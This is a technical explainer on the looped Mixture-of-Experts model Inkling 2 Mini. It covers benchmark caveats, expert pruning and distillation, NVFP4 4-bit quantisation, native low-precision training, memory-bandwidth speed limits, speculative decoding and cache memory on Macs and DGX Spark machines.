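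Comparing a looped model with itself at fewer passes can exaggerate the benefit of looping. Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 71.6 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with four runs through its layers and 2.2 per cent with one, a difference of 69 points. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* also reports a score of 56.4 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, an unlooped model of nearly the same size, which puts Ouro only 15 points ahead. This second comparison is much more useful to a buyer or a researcher, although it is imperfect because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on different data and far more of it.

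An experiment on Ouro's memory helps explain the collapse. As a model writes, its attention layers store results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. A looped model normally stores separate results for every pass. When the researchers kept only those from the last pass, Ouro's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 78.9 to one decimal place. When they kept only those from the first pass, it fell to 18.7, even though Ouro still made four passes for every new token. The first pass had left the earlier tokens too incompletely processed for later passes to use, and a model that stops after one pass has only these incomplete results to work with.

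The damage from changing the number of passes depends heavily on how many the model was trained with. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a small model always trained with four passes had a loss of 1.97 with four passes and 6.01 with one. It typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent with four passes and 0.25 per cent with one. A version trained with random numbers of passes had a low loss at every number of passes, and its loss at four was no higher than the first model's.

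Thinking Machines Lab varied the number of passes for its research model, which should have limited the damage. But Ladhak and colleagues found that this isn't enough by itself. They drew the number of loops evenly from one to five, the same range as the variable-loop model's, and at one loop the looped model still did worse than ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. They call this shortfall the "one-loop tax".

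Two changes removed the tax. First, the model moves only part of the way toward each loop's new result, by a learned amount that depends on the token. Second, every update to the weights combines examples that use one loop with examples that use several. When the researchers instead used the same number of loops for all the examples in an update, the one-loop score fell, even when they chose one loop for a third of the updates. A likely reason is that each of those updates adjusted the weights for only one number of loops, while a mixed update has to work for both kinds of example.

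*LoopFormer* (2026) gives the model the planned number of loops as part of its input and trains it on both a full run and a shorter one. A penalty pushes the short run's result toward that of the full run. Without some training of this kind, a short run is only the first part of a full run. The researchers needed this method because simply letting looped models exit early had left the later loops doing little useful work.

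The benefit of looping looks more modest in models that do about as well with one loop as ordinary models do. The 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model from Ladhak and colleagues averaged 65.1 per cent over ten tests with one loop and 72.4 with four, while its ordinary counterpart averaged 65.7. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 66.1 with one loop and 70.8 with four, against 65.0 for its counterpart. Four loops therefore added about 6 to 7 points over an ordinary model, whereas the variable-loop model's average differed by 23 points between one pass and three. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the tests are different and the Nvidia models hadn't yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

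The further training may make looping more valuable. Koi-4B, a finished assistant built with the same method, scores an estimated 18 on the Intelligence Index with one loop, the same as the unlooped Qwen3.5-4B, and 29 with four. This 11-point gain is large, and it is credible because the one-loop score matches an ordinary model's. Looping therefore appears to help a good deal, but much less than the DeepSWE row suggests.

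Tests with a long series of steps also magnify small differences in ability. Suppose a programming task takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on one step in 134 would complete 47.4 per cent of the tasks, and a model that makes a mistake on one in 21 would complete 0.7 per cent. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a roughly sixfold rise in the error rate could produce the whole drop on DeepSWE. The same effect may also be why the one-pass model does so much better on SWE-bench Verified than on DeepSWE, solving 56.3 per cent of the tasks.

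The one-pass model clearly still works on some tasks. It scores 86.6 per cent on OmniDocBench, a document-reading test, and 70.0 on MCP Atlas, while Ouro could hardly answer a competition problem with a single pass. The one-pass model's factual recall also seems intact, since more passes don't improve it. Stopping early mostly hurts work that needs many dependent steps, which is what we would expect if the passes provide those steps. But too little training at one pass could hurt the same kind of work, and the published scores can't separate the two causes.

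Similar mistakes can distort comparisons between looped models. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) examines models that control when they stop looping. With few loops, one such model seemed to predict much better than a baseline trained with random numbers of loops, but only about 4 per cent of the baseline's training sequences had used three loops or fewer. When the researchers raised this share to about 43 per cent, the model's advantage with few loops shrank from 0.0157 to 0.0016 bits per byte, another measure of prediction error. The remaining difference was within the noise.

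A fair test would train a separate 24-layer model that uses one pass throughout training, with the same data and the same practice at agent tasks. *CHASE* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a small scale with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. On a hard arithmetic exercise, an unlooped model with four layers got 7.5 per cent of the answers right, while a looped model that ran four layers six times got 99.4 per cent. An unlooped model with 24 separate layers, which applies the same number of layers in total, got 37.5 per cent. The looped model's advantage can't come from running the baseline at an unfamiliar depth, because each model was tested at the depth used in its training. But the exercise suits a loop because it repeats one simple operation many times, which ordinary programming doesn't do.

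Thinking Machines Lab trained an unlooped version to compare computing costs. That version's scores on the tests in the table would show how much of the 46.7 points on DeepSWE is due to looping. Until those scores are available, the comparison between three passes and five is the more trustworthy part of the table, because both are within the model's trained range and three passes are enough to avoid the point where stopping early hurt performance badly.

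### The JobBench gap has another cause

With three passes, the variable-loop model should behave much like Inkling 2 Mini, and the two score within four points of each other on ten of the twelve tests. However, the Mini leads by 10.3 points on BrowseComp and trails by 14.2 on JobBench, where it scores 49.6 per cent and the variable-loop model scores 63.8.

Both models make three passes, so the number of passes can't explain either gap. More passes wouldn't close the gaps either. With five, the variable-loop model scores almost the same on JobBench as it does with three, and it still scores below the Mini on BrowseComp. Each model wins one of the two tests by a wide margin, so neither is simply better.

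The models must therefore differ in their training or in how the lab tested them. For example, the lab may have trained the Mini more on web search and less on the kind of work in JobBench. The test set-up could also cause the gap if one model had more time, or better instructions for submitting its work. Since both models' weights are public, an outside researcher could run them on JobBench with identical tools and settings. If the gap remained, the cause would be in the weights.

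Whatever the cause, a score changed by 14 points without any change in looping, more than twice the largest difference between three passes and five. Comparisons within the variable-loop model avoid this problem because the weights are the same at every depth. But its results are weaker evidence about the Mini, especially for search and office work, where the two models differ most.

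## How the weights were cut to about 20 GB

Looping means Inkling 2 Mini doesn't have to store extra layers. Thinking Machines Lab also took two steps to shrink the layers that the model does store. It removed two-thirds of the experts during training, which left 26.4 billion parameters, and it trained most of the weights in a format that takes about 4.5 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. Ollama lists the resulting download at 20 GB.

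### Choosing which experts to remove

Experts are the obvious place to save memory in a Mixture-of-Experts model, because they hold most of the weights. The Mini's published sizes are enough to estimate how much they hold. Let *E* be the weights in all the experts and *R* the rest of the model, both in billions. A token uses 8 of every 128 experts, or one-sixteenth of *E*, so:

*E* + *R* = 26.4 (total parameters)

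*E*/16 + *R* = 3.4 (active parameters)

Subtracting one line from the other gives about 24.5 billion weights in the experts and 1.9 billion in everything else. If all 24 layers have 128 experts, each expert has about 8 million weights.

Those are the experts left after pruning. If the lab cut two-thirds of the experts from every layer, each layer started with 384, and the unpruned Mini would have had about 75 billion parameters. RigBase lists the same number of experts for Inkling 2 Small. The match may only reflect a shared design, and it doesn't mean that the lab made the Mini by pruning Inkling 2 Small, which has 48 layers.

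Pruning may also explain why the Mini uses 13 per cent of its weights for each token, while the first Inkling uses 4 per cent. If the router already picked eight experts before pruning, each token used 3.4 billion of 75 billion weights, or 4.5 per cent. The share would then have risen to 13 per cent because the lab removed experts that most tokens weren't using.

To decide which experts to remove, a developer usually runs the model on sample text and records the router's choices. The simplest rule is to remove the experts picked least often. Many methods also measure how much each expert changes the list of numbers for a token, because a rarely picked expert can have a large effect when it is used. Suppose expert A handles one token in 50 and changes the list by 10 units on average, while expert B handles one token in 10 and changes it by 1 unit on average. Counting picks ranks B higher,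 but multiplying frequency by average change ranks A higher, with a score of 0.2 against 0.1 for B.

A more direct test is to switch an expert off and measure how much the layer's output changes. This is slow in a model with 24 × 384 = 9,216 experts. The results also depend on which other experts have already been removed, because two experts that do similar work can each look dispensable while the other is present.

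The sample text matters as much as the selection rule. A developer who uses only code will keep the experts that help with `return price * quantity` but may delete ones that the model needs for chemistry or Portuguese. That loss might be acceptable for a programming model. Constantin reports the size of the lab's cut and the retraining that followed, but not the selection rule or the sample text. Readers can't determine either from the released weights, which include only the experts the lab kept.

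### What the retraining repairs

After a cut, the router picks the best eight experts from those that remain. If the lab had chosen which experts to keep at random, fewer than three of a token's original eight would have survived on average. A careful choice keeps more of them, but many tokens still go to substitutes that were not trained to handle them. The average expert also receives three times as many tokens, one in 16 instead of one in 48.

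The errors spread to later layers, because each layer was trained on the output that earlier layers produced before the cut. In the looped block, the altered list also passes through the same cut-down layers two more times.

Further training, which the lab calls "healing", lets the surviving experts, the router and the rest of the model adjust to one another. According to Constantin, the lab used 1 trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. The larger model may have written the text, or it may have supplied its probabilities for each next token in existing text. Both are forms of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

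The smaller model would learn more per token from the larger model's probabilities. When it trains on `return price * quantity` in an ordinary file, it learns only that `quantity` came after the asterisk. A larger model might give `quantity` 85 per cent, `qty` 8 per cent and an opening bracket 4 per cent, so the smaller one also learns which alternatives are reasonable. Either method can restore some of what was lost with the deleted experts, up to what the remaining weights can hold.

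One trillion tokens is a lot of retraining, about a forty-fifth of the text that the lab used to train the first Inkling from scratch and far more than a hobbyist could afford. *inkling tiny preview*, an unofficial model made from Inkling-Small, keeps only 8 of the 256 experts in each Mixture-of-Experts layer and was retrained lightly with LoRA. Its developer warns that it "can and will" produce incoherent and nonsensical text. However, it lost 97 per cent of its experts, a much harsher cut than the lab's, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much of the Mini's quality comes from the retraining.

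FriendliAI's *Kimi K2.6 519B NVFP4*, a page for a pruned version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, describes a milder and more informative case. The model reliably handles code, mathematics, tool use and short answers but starts to repeat itself in long text. Adjusting how it picks tokens doesn't reliably stop the repetition, and the real remedy, according to the page, is to restore some of the experts. A test with short answers would miss this damage, so Inkling 2 Mini's score on the long tasks in DeepSWE is better evidence that the healing worked than a high score on a multiple-choice exam would be. DeepSWE covers only programming, though, and a pruned model could still be weak in areas that the lab didn't test.

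### How NVFP4 stores a weight in about 4.5 bits

At 16 bits each, the remaining weights would take up 26.4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 52.8 billion bytes, or about 53 GB. NVFP4, a format from Nvidia, gives each weight 4 bits. One bit is the sign, two set the rough size (the exponent) and one chooses between two values of that size. The three bits after the sign can represent eight values:

| Bits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
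|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The values are close together near zero and further apart at the top, with none between 4 and 6. They have to be scaled to fit real weights, so NVFP4 divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scale.

*Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with 10, 20, 30 and 40. A real block has 16 weights, which are usually small fractions. Dividing by the scale should turn 40, the largest number, into 6, the largest 4-bit value. That would take a scale of 40 ÷ 6, or about 6.67, but the 8-bit format has no 6.67, so the scale becomes 6.5. The computer divides every number by 6.5 and rounds the result to the nearest value in the table above. To use the numbers later, it multiplies the rounded values by 6.5.

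| Original number | Divided by 6.5 | Stored value | Stored bits | Number after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 0011 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 3.08 | 3 | 0101 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 4.62 | 4 | 0110 | 26 |
| 40 | 6.15 | 6 | 0111 | 39 |

Three of the numbers come back almost unchanged, but 30 becomes 26, an error of 13 per cent, because its scaled value falls in the gap between 4 and 6.

NVFP4 also uses one scale for the whole tensor, the table of weights that contains the blocks, because the 8-bit block scales can't represent very small numbers well. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, the block needs a scale of 0.03 ÷ 6 = 0.005. The nearest 8-bit number is about 0.0059, which is 17 per cent too large and would distort all 16 weights. NVFP4 avoids this by choosing a tensor scale that makes the largest block scale 448, the highest number the 8-bit format can hold. If the largest weight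 in the tensor is 0.672, the tensor scale is 0.672 ÷ (6 × 448) = 0.00025. The block then stores 0.005 ÷ 0.00025 = 20, which the 8-bit format can represent exactly.

A block of 16 weights therefore takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits for the weights and 8 for the scale, or 4.5 bits per weight. At full precision, the 72-bit block would take 256 bits. The tensor scale adds 32 bits, which is negligible when millions of weights share it. Each expert in the Mini has its own tensor scale, and Unsloth notes that programs that run the model have to support these separate scales.

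Cook and colleagues also tested which part of this format causes the damage. They converted Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model from Meta, then restored full precision to one part of the format at a time. Restoring the block scales made little difference, but restoring the values removed the damage completely. Most of the damage came from numbers that land around 5 after scaling, like the 30 in the example.

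They scale each block twice, once so that its largest number becomes 6 and once so that it becomes 4, and keep the version with the smaller error. A block of 10, 20, 30 and 40 fits exactly when its largest number becomes 4, because dividing by 10 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. A block of 15, 30, 120 and 180 fits exactly when its largest number becomes 6 but poorly when it becomes 4, so neither choice suits every block. Jack Cook later wrote the lab's account of its 4-bit training, but it isn't clear whether the Mini uses this technique.

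### Eight bits for the last four layers

Thinking Machines Lab uses a more precise format, MXFP8, for the Mini's last four layers. Each weight gets 8 bits and each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of (8 × 32 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 bits. The 8-bit values are much closer together and can represent 10, 20, 30 and 40 exactly. Rounding usually changes a number by at most about 6 per cent, while in NVFP4 a number that equals 5 after scaling changes by 20 per cent.

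Other developers protect the end of the model too. *NVFP4* (2025), a paper on training in 4 bits, recommends keeping a small share of sensitive layers in higher precision, often less than 15 per cent of the network. The final layers need it because they produce a wider range of numbers and finer differences than 4 bits can express. There are also few layers left to correct an error there before it affects the probabilities for the next token. The lab protected four layers out of 24, or about 17 per cent, which is close to the paper's advice.

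### Where the 20 GB goes

If every weight took 4.5 bits, the model would need 26.4 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 15 GB. The other 5 GB comes from weights with higher precision. Hugging Face describes the experts as a mixture of NVFP4 and MXFP8. Assuming that everything apart from the experts takes 16 bits, the earlier estimate of the experts' size gives this breakdown:

| Part of the model | Weights (billions) | Bits per weight | Memory (GB) |
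|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in layers 1 to 20 | 20.4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Experts in layers 21 to 24 | 4.1 | 8.25 | 4.2 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 16 | 3.7 |
| Total | 26.4 | | 19.4 |

The total is close enough to 20 GB to make the breakdown plausible. Some of the remaining half a gigabyte could be the drafter, a small model that predicts several tokens ahead to save time. Hugging Face reports that the lab includes one "at a small memory cost".

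Unsloth's copies offer a rough check. One expands the MXFP8 weights to 16 bits and leaves the NVFP4 experts unchanged, which should add about 4 GB and bring the total to about 23.4 GB. Unsloth advises having 24 GB of memory for it. A different mixture of formats could produce similar totals, so the agreement doesn't prove that each row is right.

The 1.9 billion weights outside the experts are 7 per cent of the total but take up almost a fifth of the memory. Compressing them further would save at most 2.7 GB, and every token uses nearly all of them, so errors in them would affect everything the model writes.

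TrustList reports that the lab considers an Apple computer with 32 GB of memory sufficient for the laptop version. The model fits in that much memory only with both pruning and compression. Without either, it would take about 151 GB. Pruning alone would reduce it to 53 GB, and compression alone, with the same mixture of formats, to about 51 GB.

### Training in 4 bits or converting afterwards

Most compressed models are trained as 16-bit models, and developers round the weights to fewer bits afterward. They often use calibration, which means running sample text through the model to find the rounding scales that do the least harm. Because the model was trained with the precise weights, it doesn't adapt to the rounded ones.

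Cook and colleagues tested plain rounding to NVFP4 on six Llama and Qwen models, rounding both the weights and the numbers that pass between layers. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity rose in every model, from 4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen (12.22 to 12.68) to 40 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (2.86 to 4.00). Better conversion methods reduce the loss, but with a range this wide it is hard to predict for a new model.

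With native 4-bit training, the model uses rounded weights from the start. The computer keeps a precise copy of each weight and uses a rounded version to predict the next token. It then works out how to reduce the error and applies the change to the precise copy. The precise copy is necessary because each change is tiny. If the computer stored only the rounded weight, a 3 that should rise by 0.01 would be rounded back to 3 every time. In the precise copy, the changes add up until the weight rounds to 4.

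Training therefore corrects for the effects of rounding along with the model's other errors. At the end, the lab can release the rounded weights the model has been using all along. This is why Constantin can report that the Mini loses nothing in conversion.

Thinking Machines' *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published a week before the Mini's release, explains how the lab did this with Inkling 2 Small. The lab used NVFP4 for the experts' forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and MXFP8 for the backward pass, which calculates the changes to the weights. The two passes have different problems. Random errors in the backward pass mostly cancel out because each change averages over many tokens, but a consistent bias, such as always rounding 3.2 to 3, adds up over thousands of steps.

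The lab's remedy includes stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down partly at random. It would round 3.2 down to 3 in 80 per cent of cases and up to 4 in the other 20 per cent, so the average is exactly 3.2. Each result is less accurate than with ordinary rounding, but the average is what matters over a long training run.

The lab kept the same formats through reinforcement learning, so the model in training used the same numerical precision as the one people download. *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), from LMSYS, the group that develops the SGLang model server, suggests that 4-bit experts do little harm at this stage. In its experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model earned almost the same rewards throughout training with any of five low-precision set-ups as with 16-bit numbers. The Qwen model is a Mixture-of-Experts model close to the Mini's size, but it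 has no loops.

Speed is the lab's other reason for training this way. Nvidia's GB300 processors can do NVFP4 arithmetic three times as fast as MXFP8. The speed gains for Inkling 2 Small were much smaller, at 8 per cent in pretraining and 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, partly because only some of the work used NVFP4. The lab has described this recipe for Inkling 2 Small but not for the Mini. The Mini came out two weeks later and uses the same two formats, so it was probably trained in a similar way.

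### What 4-bit training still costs

Training with coarser numbers can make a model worse than training in 16 bits, even if nothing is lost in conversion. Cook and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, close to the Mini's proportions, in both NVFP4 and 16 bits, and the NVFP4 version had the higher loss. Choosing between 4 and 6 for each block closed 22.3 per cent of the gap.

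A gap in loss can be too small to notice when using the model. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, and it scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. With 8-bit training, it scored 62.62 per cent. But knowledge exams may not be the most sensitive test, because small errors do more damage in the long programming tasks that the Mini is for.

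The Mini may well lose less quality from 4-bit training than the model in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, who used NVFP4 for the backward pass as well. Measuring the loss would require training a 16-bit version of the Mini in the same way, which is too expensive for almost anyone except the lab. Some earlier recipes reduce the loss by switching to higher precision near the end of training, but the finished model then has to be converted to run in 4 bits, which brings back the problem that native training avoids.

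### The same rounding error on every pass

Rounding errors can do more harm in a looped model. In an ordinary model, three successive layers have different weights and therefore different errors, which partly cancel. If each error shifts the list of numbers by one unit in an unrelated direction, the typical total shift is √3, or about 1.7 units. A looped layer has the same error on all three passes. If the error shifts the list in the same direction each time, the total is 3 units. The real total is probably between the two, because the list changes from pass to pass and the router may pick different experts.

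A volunteer's conversion of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs each of its layers twice, fits this account. Pečiukonis (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B-NVFP4A16*, reports that the model solved 81 of 100 school mathematics problems after plain rounding to NVFP4, while an 8-bit copy solved 89. The 4-bit copy summarised articles just as well. Pečiukonis concludes that rounding errors compound over the two passes and break long reasoning, but not shorter tasks.

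This is weak evidence for a special problem with loops. With 100 questions, a gap of eight could easily be chance, and it shrinks to four when the answers are read more leniently. Pečiukonis didn't test the 16-bit original on these problems or convert an unlooped model for comparison, and ordinary models also get worse after plain rounding. Another possible cause is that the conversion rounded one unusually influential weight to 4 bits along with the rest. A mixed version that keeps this weight and some others in 8 bits matched the 8-bit copy's reasoning, which suggests that precision matters more for some weights than for others but fits both explanations.

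Native training should especially help with repeated errors. The Mini trains with its loop running and uses the rounded weights on all three passes, so any error that builds up affects the prediction, and training can adjust the other weights to counter it. The lab seems to have relied on this, since the experts in the 12 looped layers are in the 4-bit format and the four layers with extra precision all come after the loop.

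## Running the model on a Mac or a DGX Spark

Inkling 2 Mini runs on an Apple-silicon Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or on a single Nvidia DGX Spark desktop. TrustList reports that the lab recommends a graphics card with 32 GB of its own memory for other machines. The graphics processor in a Mac or a DGX Spark shares memory with the rest of the system. After loading the 20 GB of weights, a 32 GB Mac has about 12 GB left for the operating system, other programs and the text being processed.

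The 32 GB recommendation for graphics cards leaves some room to spare. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) advises about 24 GB and includes a result from a 16 GB AMD card running a more heavily compressed copy.

### Programs and converted copies

Several programs can run the model. vLLM and SGLang are servers that handle many requests at once, mostly on Nvidia hardware. llama.cpp runs on ordinary computers, including Macs and machines with AMD cards. Ollama is easier to set up because it downloads and starts the model with one command. It also offers a version for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* also lists two desktop apps, LM Studio and Jan.

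Older versions of these programs won't work because they can't send a token back through layers it has already used. Unsloth tells llama.cpp users to get a build that supports looped layers. Five days after the release, vLLM and SGLang supported the model only in their nightly builds, which have the newest code but are less tested. Rogge (2026), in *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000*, adds that the published server settings were for data-centre processors, so owners of workstation cards had to find their own.

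llama.cpp reads GGUF files, a format that packs a model's weights and settings into a single file. Unsloth publishes GGUF copies in many sizes. To measure the damage from compression, it compared each copy's most likely next token with that of a 24 GB copy, which it describes as lossless.

| Unsloth copy | Size (GB) | Same most likely token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (UD-Q4_K_XL) | 17.6 | 98.0 |
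| 3-bit (UD-Q3_K_XL) | 13.6 | 96.3 |
| 2-bit (UD-Q2_K_XL) | 9.1 | 91.6 |
| 1-bit (UD-IQ1_S) | 7.8 | 89.4 |

In 500 tokens of code, the 4-bit copy would have a different first choice about 10 times and the 1-bit copy about 53 times. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded comment. But a plus sign in place of the asterisk in `return price * quantity` would break the function, and the percentages don't separate harmless differences from harmful ones. Since an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens per job, the 4-bit copy is a much safer choice for programming than anything smaller.

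### Why memory bandwidth limits writing speed

To write one token, the processor has to fetch every weight the token uses from memory. It does so little arithmetic with each weight that it spends most of its time waiting for the weights to arrive. A token needs about 11 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 5.4 billion weight activations. Nvidia advertises up to 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the DGX Spark. At that rate the arithmetic would take about a hundredth of a millisecond, and fetching the weights takes about a thousand times as long.

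Memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a machine can read from memory each second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Looping the layers reduces the memory needed to store the weights, but not the amount the processor has to read. Each token uses more than half a gigabyte of weights in the looped layers, even at 4.5 bits per weight, while the fast storage on the processor holds tens of megabytes. By the time the second pass begins, the weights from the start of the first pass are no longer in that storage, so the processor has to fetch them again. Estimates of how much it reads per token should therefore use 5.4 billion weights, not 3.4 billion.

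Thinking Machines Lab calculated its own ceilings for a bandwidth of 614 GB/s, Apple's figure for the fastest M5 Max laptop chip. It assumed 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes each, and counted the repeated reads. For Inkling 2 Mini, that gives 5.4 billion × 2 bytes = 10.8 GB per token and a ceiling of 614 ÷ 10.8, or about 57 tokens a second. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is dense, meaning every token uses all 27 billion of its weights. It reads 54 GB per token, so its ceiling is about 11 tokens a second.

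Using 16 bits for both models makes the comparison fair, but in practice people would run the Mini at lower precision. At 4.5 bits per weight, it reads 5.4 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 3.04 GB per token, and Qwen3.8-27B would read about 15.2 GB. Apple lists the M5 Pro's memory bandwidth as 307 GB/s, and Nvidia lists the DGX Spark's as 273 GB/s.

| Machine | Inkling 2 Mini ceiling (tokens per second) | Qwen3.8-27B ceiling (tokens per second) |
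|---|---|---|
| M5 Pro | 307 ÷ 3.04 = 101 | 307 ÷ 15.2 = 20 |
| DGX Spark | 273 ÷ 3.04 = 90 | 273 ÷ 15.2 = 18 |

These ceilings are too high for the official version of the Mini, because only its experts are in the compact formats. Based on the earlier estimate of their size, the experts account for about 3.1 billion of a text token's weight activations and about 1.8 GB of reading. The other 2.0 billion activations use 16-bit weights, which add 4.1 GB. Reading 5.9 GB in total lowers the ceiling to about 52 tokens a second on the M5 Pro and 46 on the DGX Spark. The real ceilings are slightly higher, since the model needs only one row of the table that turns tokens into numbers.

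The weights outside the experts account for more than two-thirds of this reading. Compressing them is therefore the best first step towards a faster copy, though it hardly shrinks the download. The choice of experts has little effect on speed because each token uses only a small share of them.

### What people have measured

According to RigBase, a user measured 29.95 tokens a second on a Mac mini with an M5 Pro, running a 4-bit GGUF copy in llama.cpp. This is 30 per cent of the ceiling of 101 tokens a second, but it is faster than the maximum possible speed of Qwen3.8-27B on the same chip at 4.5 bits without a draft model, a small helper model described below.

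Much of the shortfall probably comes from the software. At 30 tokens a second, each token takes 33 milliseconds, and reading 3.04 GB takes 10 of them. The other 23 milliseconds average about half a millisecond for each of the 48 layer computations. Every layer involves many small operations, such as choosing experts and gathering their weights, and each operation adds a fixed delay. A program written before looped Mixture-of-Experts models were common may handle these steps inefficiently.

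Results from graphics cards support this explanation. An RTX 4090 produced 57 tokens a second with the official weights, while an older RTX 3090, which has slightly less bandwidth, reached 152 with a modified version of llama.cpp and a nearly exact copy of the model. Neither used a draft model. On the 16 GB AMD card, a 3-bit copy of the Mini was slower than a 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B, at 20.8 tokens a second against 25.6. The AMD result came from a version of llama.cpp released the same day as the model, so it reflects that version more than it reflects looping. It also shows that the lab's theoretical speeds can be a poor guide to buying hardware.

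The highest reported speeds on Apple computers come from EXO Labs, which makes software for running models locally and worked with Thinking Machines Lab on the Mini. EXO reported 125 tokens a second on an M5 Max MacBook Pro and 210 on an M5 Ultra desktop. It says its software ran at 30 tokens a second after three hours of work and at 210 a day later. RigBase treats the MacBook and desktop figures as vendor claims because EXO didn't state the compression or text length. An independent test on an M5 Ultra measured 83.4 tokens a second. That test used an 8-bit copy of the model, which takes longer to read than a 4-bit one, so EXO didn't necessarily exaggerate its result.

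### How the draft model speeds up writing

DSpark, the draft model included with the Mini, speeds up writing through speculative decoding. This helps when memory bandwidth limits speed, because the main model reads far less data from memory to check several proposed tokens than to write them one by one.

*Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand D N, 2026) describes the process on the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The draft model proposes seven tokens, and Inkling 2 Mini calculates its own probabilities for all seven positions at once. It keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own, so each step produces one to eight tokens.

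After `return price`, the draft model might propose `*`, `quantity`, a line break and `print`. If the main model accepts the first three but predicts a new function instead of `print`, it keeps those three tokens and adds `def`, producing four tokens in one step. The main model discards anything proposed after `print`, because it was based on a rejected token.

A poor guess wastes time but does not make the answer worse. Hugging Face says the first Inkling's draft model leaves the output exactly the same. When a program picks tokens partly at random, a rule preserves the main model's probabilities. Suppose the draft model gives `quantity` a probability of 80 per cent and the main model gives it 40 per cent. The program accepts the proposal half the time, and otherwise picks from the tokens that the draft model rated too low. `quantity` then appears in 80 × ½ = 40 per cent of cases, as it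 would without a draft model.

The gain depends on how predictable the text is. If the main model accepts each guess with probability *p*, the average number of tokens per step is:

(1 − *p*⁸) ÷ (1 − *p*)

This gives about 2.0 tokens when *p* is 0.5, 4.2 when *p* is 0.8 and 5.7 when *p* is 0.9. Ordinary code has many predictable stretches, such as closing brackets and repeated names, so it should benefit more than unusual prose.

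A Mixture-of-Experts model gains less than this, because the router sends different tokens to different experts. If it chose at random, eight tokens would use about 52 of the 128 experts in a layer, compared with 8 for a single token. Checking eight tokens together would then mean reading about 16 GB, up from 5.9 GB for one token but still much less than the 47 GB for eight separate steps. Neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than they would under random routing.

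Inkling 2 Mini can run much faster on a DGX Spark with a draft model. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini*, updated the day after the release, reports 47.7 tokens a second with the draft model. By 27 November, Anand D N had reached 101 on one benchmark, more than twice the 46-token ceiling for generating one token at a time with the official weights. At the estimated 16 GB per step, that speed would require an average of about six tokens per step, so either the draft model guesses very well on that benchmark or the tokens share many experts. Other users reached 105.5 and 112.0 tokens a second on the same benchmark with different software.

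Tuning also helped on a much faster machine. Rogge had a coding agent spend an afternoon trying different settings on a 96 GB workstation card, and the speed rose from 136 to 190.6 tokens a second over 46 valid test runs.

### The memory needed for earlier tokens

Besides its weights, the model keeps a key-value cache in memory. For every token, each attention layer calculates a key, which helps later tokens find relevant information, and a value, which is the information they receive. When the model writes `quantity`, it needs the keys and values for `price` and for the rest of the function. The cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

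This cache grows with the length of the text. The calculation is:

cache size = tokens × layer computations that store the whole text × numbers stored per token × bytes per number

If the Mini follows the first Inkling's attention pattern, only four of its 24 layers store the whole text, and looping sends each token through such layers eight times.

The cache needs room for eight sets of keys and values if the program keeps a separate set for each pass, but only four if it keeps just those from the last pass. Looped models normally keep them all, although Ouro did just as well on school mathematics with only the last set. It is unclear which approach the Mini uses. An owner could find out by loading the model with two different context lengths and comparing the memory it takes.

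The estimates below cover both cases. They assume that each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, a common size in models of this kind, and that each number takes 16 bits.

| Length of text (tokens) | Separate cache for each pass (GB) | One cache for all passes (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 131,072 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.8 | 16.4 |

The other 20 layers, which need only recent tokens, would add less than 0.1 GB. If all 48 layer computations stored the whole text instead, a million tokens would need almost 200 GB.

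A measured result makes these estimates plausible. RigBase lists two RTX 3090 cards, with 48 GB in total, running a 4-bit copy with room for up to 458,752 tokens. Under the same assumptions, a separate cache for each pass would take 15 GB at that length, which would fit in memory alongside the weights. If every layer stored the whole text, the cache would take 90 GB, or 45 GB at 8 bits, and neither would fit.

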